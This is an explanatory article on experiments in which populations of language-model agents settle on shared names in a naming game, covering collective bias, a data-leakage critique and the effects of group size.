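# How language-model agents negotiate shared behaviour, and what this means for coexistence with AI

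## What does it mean for language-model agents to negotiate and align their behaviour?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, decides what to write or do next. When several agents interact repeatedly, their behaviour can settle into shared patterns that no programmer specified. In May 2025, City St George's, University of London, published a press statement about an experiment on such agents. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science there and the study's senior author, said in the statement that AI no longer just talks but "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours", as people do. He said that understanding how these agents operate is "key to leading our coexistence with AI, rather than being subject to it".

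*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the paper behind the statement, is more cautious. It calls understanding how AI systems develop conventions a critical first step towards managing their behaviour, and leaves groups that mix people and agents to future work. The experiment was a naming game, in which software repeatedly pairs agents at random and rewards both if they pick the same name from a list. The agents could not write to each other and learned only what their partners had picked. Baronchelli's three verbs, in their ordinary sense, therefore cover much more than his agents did.

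### What an agent is, and why copies differ

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model keeps nothing between requests. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model instructions and a record of what has happened so far, sends its reply as a message or carries it out as an action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

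An agent's memory in this setup is text in its prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote a prompt with a fixed part, which set out the rules and the points, and a part that their software rewrote before every encounter. The changing part listed the agent's last five encounters, including both players' choices, whether they matched and how many points the agent earned. Without those lines, the agent would be in the same position as at its first move. At the end of the prompt, the researchers asked for a prediction of what a player with this history would do next, and they used the prediction as the player's move.

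The agents in each of these populations were copies of a single model, but they did not all act alike, partly because the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had an empty memory and a choice between the letters Q and M, it picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials.

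Identical copies behaved differently after a single random draw gave them different histories. A copy that had played Q and seen its partner play M went on to play M 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a copy that had played M and seen its partner play Q. These are the two sides of one failed encounter. Each copy nearly always switches to what the other has just played, so if the same two met again at once, they would very probably still fail to match.

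### Four activities under one verb

"Negotiates" has a technical history in Baronchelli's field. In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues used "negotiation" for a process of opinion formation that depends on memory and feedback, and they contrasted it with processes that resemble herding. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* likewise treats each step of the naming game as a negotiation between a speaker and a hearer. The supplement to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up to the naming-game study, still uses the word this way. Baronchelli probably uses the verb in this sense, which doesn't involve making offers or giving reasons.

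A general reader will think of something else, and in fact at least four activities could answer to the statement:

- Tacit convergence on a convention: agents come to act alike because each adjusts to what it has met, and no one proposes anything.
- Explicit bargaining: agents that want different outcomes exchange offers until they reach a deal or walk away.
- Rule-making: agents state a rule for future cases and often say what will happen to whoever breaks it.
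- Dispute: agents take incompatible positions and persist in them.

Convergence and bargaining are the easiest pair to confuse, but their payoffs differ, as two tables from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) show. Two people, A and B, want to have dinner together and must each choose between two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

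| Coordination game | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which the players gain by making the same choice, whichever it is. A only needs to know where B will be. She does not care which restaurant it is, so B does not have to persuade her. If they can speak, one of them can simply name a restaurant. If they cannot, meeting once by luck will probably be enough to settle where they go, because returning to the same place gives a payoff of 1 as long as the other returns too, and switching alone gives 0.

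Now let A like Luigi's better and B like Fabio's better, while both still prefer any dinner together to none.

| Conflict of interest | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Information is no longer enough, because A may know that B wants Fabio's and still not know whether to give way. Each has a reason to hold out, hoping the other will yield. Suppose they choose independently and at random, with A going to Luigi's two times in three and B one time in three. At these odds, neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They then meet on only four evenings in nine, and each averages a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either could have had by giving in. If both go wherever a shared coin toss sends them, each averages 3/2. But one of them has to propose the coin toss and the other has to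 accept it, so they now have a reason to discuss offers, turn-taking and favours in return.

Two parties can sometimes settle a conflict of interest without talking. A pair that dines every week might slide into always going to Luigi's, with B putting up with it, and the economist Robert Sugden has argued that conventions of property could arise without any agreement in games where interests conflict. But B would still have a motive to reopen the question, which nobody has in the first table. Pure conflict is the other extreme. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so talking is again of little use because no deal would leave both better off. Bargaining belongs to the wide range of cases between these extremes.

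The 2025 naming game tested coordination. Two agents earned 100 points each if they picked the same name and lost 50 each if they didn't, whichever names they picked. The results are therefore not evidence for or against language-model agents' ability to bargain.

Rule-making differs from both in that the agreement comes first and the behaviour follows. Philosophers long doubted that language could have started this way, because people would have needed language to reach the agreement. Bertrand Russell joked about a parliament of speechless elders meeting to agree on what to call a cow. Language-model agents already have a language, so they could agree on rules from the start if the experimenter gave them a channel to communicate. But agreeing on a rule doesn't guarantee that they would follow it.

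Finally, disagreement requires more than mismatched choices. When two agents in the naming game pick different names, both lose points and both usually switch, which is more a failure to coordinate than a disagreement. The closest thing to a dispute in the 2025 study came from a minority of agents that kept using one name regardless of the outcome, but the researchers had scripted them to do so.

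### Conventions and norms

Shared behaviours also differ in whether they are conventions. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how a practice can be conventional when nobody ever agreed to it. His account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The stock example of a convention is driving on the right. For a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation to count as a convention, Lewis requires that everyone conform and expect everyone else to conform. They must have roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes, and each must prefer that everyone conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another regularity that they would have preferred in the same way if nearly everyone had followed it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone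 knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The agents in the naming game probably don't fully have a convention in that sense. When critics objected to the 2025 results, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, described the game to several models and asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered every time that there was one opponent. An agent whose prompt suggests only a two-player game can hardly have expectations about a community, let alone share common knowledge with it.

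Lewis's critics argue that a convention requires less knowledge than he supposed. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another with similar effort. Others, among them Ken Binmore, reject the common-knowledge condition itself. The definition in the reply is similarly undemanding, in that a convention is a pattern that a community shares, the outcome that everyone expects where two or more equivalent actions are open. Such a definition is the practical choice for work on agents, since an experimenter can observe what agents do but has no good way to establish what is common knowledge among them. Here, a convention therefore means a shared way of acting that people or agents follow because others do, where another way would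 have served as well.

A norm is a shared rule about what one ought to do, usually backed by approval, blame or sanctions. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri ties social norms to situations in which interests conflict but both sides could still gain. Her example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these amounts does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

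In Bicchieri's account, a social norm of cooperation exists when enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that those others may punish or reward them. People who believe their conditions are met rank mutual cooperation first, which turns the social dilemma into a coordination game for them. If they stop trusting the others to cooperate, they face the dilemma again.

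By this standard, the naming game produced no norms. Agents gave up nothing by conforming, and they could not blame one another. The 50-point penalty came from the rules of the game and applied equally to both players. Quadir's statement still contains the phrase "linguistic norms", and *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) explicitly uses "norm" for both regulations and conventions, as a first approximation.

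Philosophers also dispute the line between conventions and norms. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that conventions carry an "ought" of their own, which Lewis's definition leaves out. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who rely on a regularity come to expect it of one another and to resent breaches. For language-model agents, the distinction matters mainly because the two claims require different evidence. Matching behaviour is good evidence of a convention if other behaviour would have worked as well. To claim a norm, a researcher also needs evidence that agents keep the rule even when breaking it would benefit them, and that they do so because others expect it of them. Blame or punishment after a breach would be one sign of such an expectation.

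### Convergence, alignment and coexistence

In Baronchelli's sentence, "aligns" most naturally means that agents come to behave in the same way, or converge. In AI safety, alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend or value. Quadir explained it in much the same way in a second statement, in August 2026, about the follow-up study. Baronchelli and his co-authors also use the word in this sense in the abstract of their 2025 paper, where they mention AI systems that align with human values.

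Agents can converge without being aligned, or the reverse. One of Lewis's own examples of a coordination problem is a group of contented oligopolists, each of whom sets his prices within the range he expects the others to choose. Software agents that did the same would converge completely, at their customers' expense. Conversely, two agents that each serve a client faithfully may fail to agree on anything. Evidence of convergence therefore does not show whether agents are aligned. The August 2026 statement includes a similar caution. The bias that the researchers measured is a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what their group settles on, and they do not present it as a departure from human values.

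The 2025 statement never defines "coexistence". A year earlier, Baronchelli had written that new rules should help bring about a world where humans and machines coexist to the benefit of humans, "if not of both parties". Somyajit Chakraborty, in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, goes further and proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", a relationship in which people and AI systems develop together under institutions that keep it reciprocal, reversible and legitimate. Mutualism presupposes that AI systems can benefit from the relationship, and the naming-game studies provide no evidence on whether they can.

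A more modest working definition of coexistence is enough to test Baronchelli's claim. People and AI agents coexist if they act in the same institutions over time, such as markets, workplaces or online platforms, and people keep a say over the terms. That last condition comes from Baronchelli's contrast between leading coexistence and being subject to it. People could lose their say while everything appears to run well, for example if the agents on a trading platform settled on a way of quoting prices that suited everyone for now but that the human traders could no longer change.

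## How do agents form a convention that nobody set?

Researchers use the naming game to find out whether a group can settle on a shared practice when nobody proposes one and no member can see the whole group. In the version that Flint Ashery and colleagues ran, a population normally had 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. One encounter goes like this:

1. Software draws two of the 24 agents at random.
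2. It sends each of them a prompt with the rules, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of that agent's last five encounters.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing what the other is picking.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the encounter to both records, drops whatever is now more than five encounters old, and draws the next pair.

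Every record is empty at the start, so the first picks are close to random draws.

The prompt, which Flint Ashery and colleagues print in their supplement, describes a different game from the one the agents are in. In it, Player 1 is playing Player 2 for 100 rounds, and the model has to answer which letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt doesn't mention a population or changing partners, so an agent that has met five different agents gets a record that looks like five rounds against the same Player 2. The scoring doesn't reward general agreement either, because two agents that match earn 100 points each whether or not the other 22 use their letter. If all 24 end up on one letter, neither the instructions nor the scoring required it.

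The agents also had almost no chance to deliberate. The researchers told them to think step by step but required the letter before the reason, to keep the model's own wording from swaying its choice. They also capped each reply at six tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves hardly any room for a reason. The experiment therefore measures quick reactions to a short record. In a separate check, the models correctly answered questions about the rules and the record more than 80 per cent of the time in nearly every category. The exception was Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest model, which was poor at counting how often it had played a letter.

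### The older model and its discarding rule

The naming game is older than language models. In the standard theoretical version, the minimal naming game, each agent is a few lines of code with an inventory of names that starts empty. At each step, the software picks a speaker and a hearer at random. The speaker sends the hearer a name from its inventory, or invents one if it has none. If the hearer doesn't have that name, it adds the name to its inventory. If it does, both agents delete all their other names.

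Suppose a speaker that holds Q and M meets a hearer that holds M and X. If the speaker says Q, the hearer ends up with Q, M and X. If it says M, both keep only M.

Discarding names lets a majority grow in this model. Suppose more agents hold only M than hold only Q. When a holder of M meets a holder of Q, the hearer learns the name the speaker used and now has both. Either is equally likely to speak, so the two groups lose members to these meetings at the same rate. But agents with both names meet holders of M more often than holders of Q. Three times out of four, a meeting with a holder of M leaves both agents with only M. Otherwise, the agent with both names speaks and uses Q, and its partner ends up with both names too. The larger group therefore gains members faster, and its lead tends to widen until no other name is left.

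The supplement to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* describes a two-name variant of the standard model with a fixed bias. An agent that holds both names says one of them with a set probability p, instead of the standard one half. Flint Ashery and colleagues, who simulated 10,000 runs with 24 agents, report that even a small bias makes convergence on the favoured name inevitable.

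The language-model version keeps the random pairing but changes most of the rest:

| | Minimal model | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | One agent speaks, the other listens | Both pick at once |
| Memory | An inventory of names | The last five encounters |
| After a match | Both discard every other name | Both add the match to their records |
| Available names | Those in the inventory, or a new one if it is empty | Every name on the list |

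The third row later became the subject of a dispute.

### How agreement can spread from records alone

After a single encounter, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents choosing between the letters Q and M repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time if they had matched, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if they had not. These two habits can't produce a convention by themselves. If one agent plays Q and the other plays M, both switch, so the number of agents about to play Q stays the same. It also stays the same after a match, because both agents keep their letter. If agents could remember only their latest encounter, they would keep swapping letters indefinitely, except when one occasionally broke these habits.

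Longer records matter because they show which letter recent partners played most often. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, fitted simple rules to the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a naming game with the same payoffs. The rule that fitted best was fictitious play, in which a player assumes that the next partner will act as recent partners did. If a share b of the partners in the record played a certain letter, the expected payoff from playing it is 100b − 50(1 − b), or 150b − 50, so the best choice is the letter that recent partners played most. This rule fitted better than one in which agents repeat whatever has earned them the most points. These choices don't seem to be peculiar to Gemini. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the same records to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4 per cent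 of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2 per cent.

Following recent partners amplifies a majority. Suppose there are two letters, and a share p of all the choices in a large population are M. An agent that goes with the majority of its last five partners then plays M with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is the chance that at least three of five randomly drawn partners played M. If p is 0.60, the result is 0.68. Once the records reflect this new share, the same formula gives 0.81, and after that 0.95. Real agents follow a messier rule, but the example shows that a lead can grow without any agent discarding a name.

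### What the populations did

Flint Ashery and colleagues used four models released in 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now several generations old. For each model, they averaged the rate of successful matches over 40 runs. Early encounters mostly failed, as expected when two agents choose blindly among ten letters. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one quickly became dominant. With three of the four models, the population settled on a shared letter by about round 15, while Llama-2-70b-Chat took longer.

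*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, defines a round as one pairing per member of the population. By that definition, 15 rounds of 24 agents come to 360 encounters, or about 30 for each agent.

The minimal model's success rate followed much the same curve. This match is limited support for the model, because different update rules can turn small leads into large ones and produce similar S-shaped curves.

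The researchers also varied the set-up, though only with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a comparable number of rounds, and so did agents choosing among all 26 letters of the alphabet, though not at quite the same speed. The 26-letter test was easier than it sounds, because the model overwhelmingly picked A when its record was empty, so nearly all the agents started with the same letter. These populations systematically converged on A. The ten-letter runs are better evidence, since A was not on the list and several letters competed at first.

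Later studies have found that agents don't always settle on a single convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents on fixed networks in which each could meet only three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters, and the model showed no detectable preference for any of them in 2,000 trials with an empty record. In half of the 432 runs, three or fewer letters were left after about 200 encounters, but only a minority of runs had reached a single letter by encounter 400. Neighbours could match most of the time while different parts of the network kept different letters. Passaro and colleagues found that even when any agent could meet any other, Llama 3.1 agents never reached consensus on two of the eleven word pairs tested, young/old and more/less.

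Human groups can also fail to converge. Passaro and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, groups formed a global convention when everyone could meet everyone, but not when each person had only a few fixed contacts. Language-model agents that mix freely therefore often converge on one name, but rewarding them for matching doesn't guarantee it.

### A preference that appears after play begins

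In every model, some letters became the convention far more often than others, although all ten would have served equally well. Individual bias explains part of this for the two Llama 3 models, whose agents already preferred some letters when their record was empty. Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference at that stage, yet their populations still favoured particular letters.

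To trace the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M and ran 40 populations per model.

| Model | First picks of M with an empty record | Runs ending on M | Runs ending on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2,435 of 5,000 (48.7%) | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 5,079 of 10,000 (50.8%) | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 (50.2%) | 26 | 14 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 5,010 of 10,000 (50.1%) | 36 | 4 |

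None of the first-pick figures differs significantly from an even split. The test could have missed a small individual bias, which matters because even a small bias makes the favoured option certain to win in the minimal model. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Its first picks leaned very slightly towards Q, if anything, yet all 40 populations ended on M.

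The Claude result is much weaker than the other three. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time, which misses the 5 per cent threshold that the researchers applied to first picks. The choice of names also matters. Llama-3-70B-Instruct populations settled on X over Y, and on Alice over Bob, in all 40 runs. For F and J the split was 24 to 16, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call all of these collective bias, but the evidence supports a very strong bias for some pairs of names in some models and no clear bias for others.

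Their explanation rests on a table of how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct responds to short records. At the second encounter an agent has one of four records, and these are about equally common because the first picks are nearly even. After a failure, as described earlier, the chance of M is 0.951 if the agent had played Q and 0.005 if it had played M. After a match on Q it is 0.003, and after a match on M it is 0.990. The average is

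(0.951 + 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.990) / 4 = 0.487

which is not significantly different from one half. (In the journal version, Flint Ashery and colleagues print the first figure as 0.0951. This is a misprint, since the chances of Q and M would then not add up to 1.)

Nearly all agents repeat their letter after a match and switch after a failure. The table lists the eight records of agents that did this before the third encounter. The records form four pairs that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. If the model treated the two letters alike, the two probabilities of choosing M in each pair would add up to 1.

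| Record (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance of M | Mirror image | Chance of M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, M then M, Q | 0.549 | M, Q then Q, M | 0.848 | 1.397 |
| Q, Q then Q, M | 0.936 | M, M then M, Q | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| Q, M then M, M | 1.000 | M, Q then Q, Q | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| M, M then M, M | 0.999 | Q, Q then Q, Q | 0.011 | 1.010 |

The four sums add up to 4.506. Dividing by the eight records gives an average chance of M of 0.563, so agents that were neutral at their first and second encounters lean towards M at their third.

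The top two rows, where the agent's partners had played different letters, account for 97 per cent of the excess of M over an even split. In the bottom two rows, both partners had played the same letter, and the agent almost always follows them. The largest part of the excess comes from agents that failed twice in a row. Such an agent has seen each letter once from its partners and has played each letter once itself, so only the order of events could favour one letter over the other. In that situation the model tends to choose M.

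This average treats the eight records as equally common, which is not quite right. Weighting each record by how often agents would reach it lowers the average to about 0.55. But Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the table probably understates the effect, since some agents will meet more experienced partners, who favour M more strongly. Even a small lean is enough for M to spread. Starting from 0.563, the majority formula above gives M a share of 0.62, then 0.71, 0.85 and 0.97. In a population of 24, the other letter can still win by chance when the lean is slight.

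The researchers write that this bias is not easily deducible from isolated agents. That is true of the usual test, which asks a fresh agent for its first pick. But the figures in the table are measurements of single agents, each with a record in its prompt. With two letters and up to five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 possible records, including the empty one, and a researcher could test the model on every one without running a population. Passaro and colleagues' simulated agents draw each move from probabilities that an earlier study extracted from the models for each such record.

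One still has to simulate the group, because the other agents determine how often each record comes up. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's average at the second encounter, 0.487, would suggest that Q has the edge, but M won all 40 runs. The individual model thus has a bias that is hidden when its record is empty and emerges as it interacts with others.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, causes the bias. They gave the raw version of Llama 3.1 the same records, but replaced Q and M with two random strings because the raw model favoured Q from the start. Its average probability of choosing one string rose from 0.506 with an empty record to 0.630 at the second encounter. A bias can therefore appear without fine-tuning. But the raw model favoured that string after every possible first encounter, even when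 both players had just matched on the other one. It hardly seems to be coordinating, and the test doesn't show that a population of raw models would reach a convention.

### Built in, or recalled from training?

Eleven days after the paper appeared, two social scientists posted a criticism of it. In a revised version, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the discarding rule is written into the simulation code, so the agents are bound to favour the matched name after a match. They also argue that the models may have read about such games in training and be reproducing what they read. Researchers call it data leakage, or contamination, when the test material or its answer was already in the training data.

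The second objection centres on the phrase "observationally equivalent". If agents that work out a convention would leave the same traces as agents that recite one, further runs of the same kind cannot distinguish them. In the abstract posted in May 2025, Barrie and Törnberg went further, stating that the results are "better explained by data leakage". Equivalence alone would not support that claim, because it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

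The two critics gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the critics checked its work by hand. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and said to repeat a successful move. They were less good at predicting the final outcome. GPT-4.1, whose answer the critics reproduce in full, did not identify the game as the naming game. The 14 models included Llama-3-70B-Instruct and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the other two models from the original study.

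In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models' answers describe a game between two players. GPT-4.1 took "globally" to mean the pair, and advised locking in the first successful choice for the rest of the game. This fits the earlier finding that every model they asked believed it faced a single opponent. If agents in a population followed this advice, one pair would lock in Q, another M, a third X, and the population would stay divided. Since the populations did agree, the agents must have done something other than what the models recommend when asked.

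This argument counts against the specific claim that the agents carried out a memorised strategy. It still holds if we add the other obvious habit, copying one's partner after a failure, because agents with only these two habits would merely swap letters. To reach consensus, they have to weigh several encounters against each other.

The reply is less effective against a milder version of the objection, which is that the models could have learned to follow the most frequent item in a list from game theory, or from any text in which patterns continue. In some sense they must have acquired their habits in training, since a fresh agent has nothing else to draw on except its prompt. Barrie and Törnberg note that people are in a similar position, since economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. A group of economics students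 can still form a convention even though its members have heard of conventions. The question is whether training supplied the group's outcome or only the members' habits.

There is good evidence that training did not supply the outcome. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave agents the same instructions on all eight of their networks and no information about which network they were in, so the agents could not have recalled the right outcome for their network. Yet networks with tight clusters kept more competing letters in use than open ones. Passaro and colleagues provide even clearer evidence from a simulation of 10,000 agents that all used GPT-4o's choice probabilities for the words "she" and "he". "She" won every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The agents were identical in both conditions, so the difference must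 come from who met whom. Such reversals are rare, however. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network.

Observations from the original study suggest that the agents were not reciting a known solution to the game. When the researchers started a Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct population with only Q in every record, it moved to M on its own, although the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works. Scripted minorities could also overturn a convention, which agents reciting a fixed ending would not allow. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention in their supplement that agents sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to inflict one. An agent that had recognised the game and recalled its solution would have no reason to do that.

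Recognition can also be partial. In an earlier experiment with people, according to Flint Ashery and colleagues, several participants guessed partway through that they were no longer playing with the same partner. A language-model agent whose "Player 2" keeps changing letters for no apparent reason might guess the same, but nobody seems to have checked. When the two sides asked models what kind of game this was and how many players it had, they gave the models the rules but no record of play.

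### Do the agents discard names?

Barrie and Törnberg's factual objection about discarding refers to a line in NG_module.py. The README of *AI-norms*, Barrie's copy of the project's code, lists that file and another script for generating data for the theoretical minimal model. It lists a different script, run_API.py, for the language-model agents. This suggests that the critics found the minimal model's discarding rule and attributed it to the agents, but the agents' script may also call NG_module.py.

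The published results are stronger evidence against the discarding rule. An agent that fails with Q against M and then matches on M still has the earlier Q in its record, as one of the eight records in the table of third encounters shows. The discarding rule would have removed the Q. The prompt also offers every letter on the list each time, regardless of earlier matches. The Llama 3.1 population's move from Q to M is even harder to reconcile with discarding, because agents that had kept only Q would have had no M to play.

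Flint Ashery and colleagues confused matters by replying that the update rule is "an integral part of this paradigm and is implemented accordingly", when they could have answered that their agents discard only encounters older than the last five. If the quoted sentence refers to the language-model agents, it conflicts with their own supplement. The supplement is more detailed and agrees with the data, so the agents very probably do not discard names. Anyone could confirm this in an afternoon by tracing which functions run_API.py calls.

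Agents can converge without the discarding rule. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's own simulation, a record loses only its oldest entry, and most of the ten letters still died out. On open networks, agents with shorter records matched more often. They matched in 99.6 per cent of the final encounters when they remembered two encounters, 91.5 per cent when they remembered five, and 85.2 per cent when they remembered ten. Remembering old encounters evidently keeps unsuccessful letters in use. Forgetting therefore partly replaces the discarding in the minimal model, and the experimenters decided how much the agents would forget. To that extent Barrie and Törnberg have a point, because the experimenters chose conditions that make it easier for some letter to win, even though they didn't choose which one.

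### Which tests would settle the rest

It is still unclear where the agents' habits come from. To find out, Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, or strictly controlling the training data. They doubt that disguising the game with unusual characters would be enough, because a model could still recognise its structure. An invented game has a similar weakness, though. It has to reward matching to be of much use for studying conventions, and a model may well treat any game that does so as a coordination game, whatever its name.

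A cheaper experiment would swap records between two populations, one settled on Q and the other on M. Agents in the Q population that react to what they have seen should switch to M at once. Agents that plan to keep the established letter would also switch, because they can identify that letter only from their records. The swap would therefore show how far agents depend on their records, but not why.

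A better version of the experiment would test whether agents are following the record or applying textbook knowledge. The researchers could reward agents for choosing different letters, without changing the rest of the prompt. They could also tell agents truthfully that they belong to a population of 24 and will rarely meet the same partner twice. This information should change the agents' choices if they draw on what they have read about conventions in populations, but make little difference if they only follow the most frequent letter in the record.

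Neither variation can show where a model learned to follow the most frequent letter. To find out, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, but with everything about coordination games and conventions removed for one of them, and then run a population of each in the same naming game. If both populations converged at similar rates, the literature would not explain the agreement. If only the model trained on the literature formed conventions, Barrie and Törnberg would be right about the habits, though the winning letter would still depend on which agents happened to meet.

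## How does the number of agents change what they agree on?

Most of the populations described so far had 24 agents. Two research teams have since varied the number, and their main results seem to conflict. In August 2026, Ariel Flint (the Flint Ashery of the 2025 paper) and three co-authors published *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which reports that larger populations settle more reliably on one particular word. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, report that most models stop reaching agreement once a group passes a critical size. The results probably conflict mostly because the agents in the two experiments saw very different things.

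### Simulating a million agents

Flint and colleagues kept the random pairs, payoffs and five-encounter records of the 2025 naming game, but gave agents only two words to choose from. They used eleven word pairs with social meaning, such as {man, woman}, {straight, gay} and {Black, White}. The four models they used were Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. According to Quadir, the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

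Each encounter normally takes two calls to the model, so a single round with a million agents would take two million. The researchers avoided this by putting each of the 1,365 possible records into the prompt in advance and reading off the scores that the model gave the two words at the point where its answer would appear. If the scores are w₁ and w₂, the chance of the first word is

q = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

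where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. They set it to 0.5. This gave them a table of 1,365 probabilities for each model and word pair. A simulated agent looks up its current record in the table, draws a word with the listed probability and adds the encounter to its record. Once the table is complete, the simulation no longer needs the model.

The researchers checked this shortcut in two ways, described in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper. First, they had Phi-4 answer 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible records of three encounters with the pair {his, her}. Four results differed significantly from the table, when chance alone would produce about three, and none of them changed which word the model favoured. Second, they ran live populations for three combinations of model and word pair, with 50 runs at each size for Phi-4 and 20 for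 Llama. The results closely matched those of 1,000 simulated runs.

This is good evidence that the shortcut works for small groups, but the evidence is less precise than it looks. With 50 runs, a word's share of wins can easily be seven percentage points off by chance. The results for very large populations come only from simulation.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues took 1,000 populations of 24 agents each and compared the share that ended on each word with the individual bias of fresh agents. They call any difference between the two "collective misalignment" and found three kinds.

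Interaction can amplify agents' preferences. Individual Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than expected from that preference alone. This counts as misalignment under the definition, even though the group chose the word its members favoured.

Interaction can also create a preference in agents that had none, as it did with the letters Q and M in the 2025 study. Individual agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations of them favoured "African". Finally, interaction can reverse a preference. Single agents leaned towards "straight", but populations of 24 settled on "gay". In the minimal naming game, where any bias is fixed, interaction only amplifies the bias.

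Populations of different models can converge on opposite conventions. With the pair {her, his}, Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. A developer who replaced one of these models with another could therefore get the opposite convention, and a test of fresh agents would show almost no sign of the change.

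Llama populations reversed from "straight" to "gay" only when they had at least six members. The researchers' account of small groups suggests why. With two or three agents, a few early matches are enough to put the same word in every record, and the group then keeps using it. The first picks therefore largely decide the outcome, and Llama's lean towards "straight". In a larger group, an agent that has just matched on "straight" soon meets others that haven't, so many agents have both words in their records for several encounters. Llama presumably favours "gay" when its record is mixed, and in a larger group records stay mixed long enough for this preference to change the outcome.

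### Why the outcome becomes predictable

When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the outcome became more predictable as the population grew. With three agents, "African" won 59.9 per cent of the runs that reached consensus. It won 72.0 per cent with ten agents, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Every model and word pair followed this pattern, though at very different population sizes. The researchers call the word that wins in large populations the strong word and the other the weak word.

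A rough calculation shows why size has this effect. Suppose that agents with no records choose either word with equal probability, but the model's responses to later records lean slightly towards one word. Among N first picks, the share of either word typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√N. That is ten percentage points for 24 agents, but only half a point for 10,000. The model's lean doesn't shrink as the population grows. In a small population, the word that happens to be picked more at the start will often win, whereas in a large one the chance imbalance is too small to overcome the lean.

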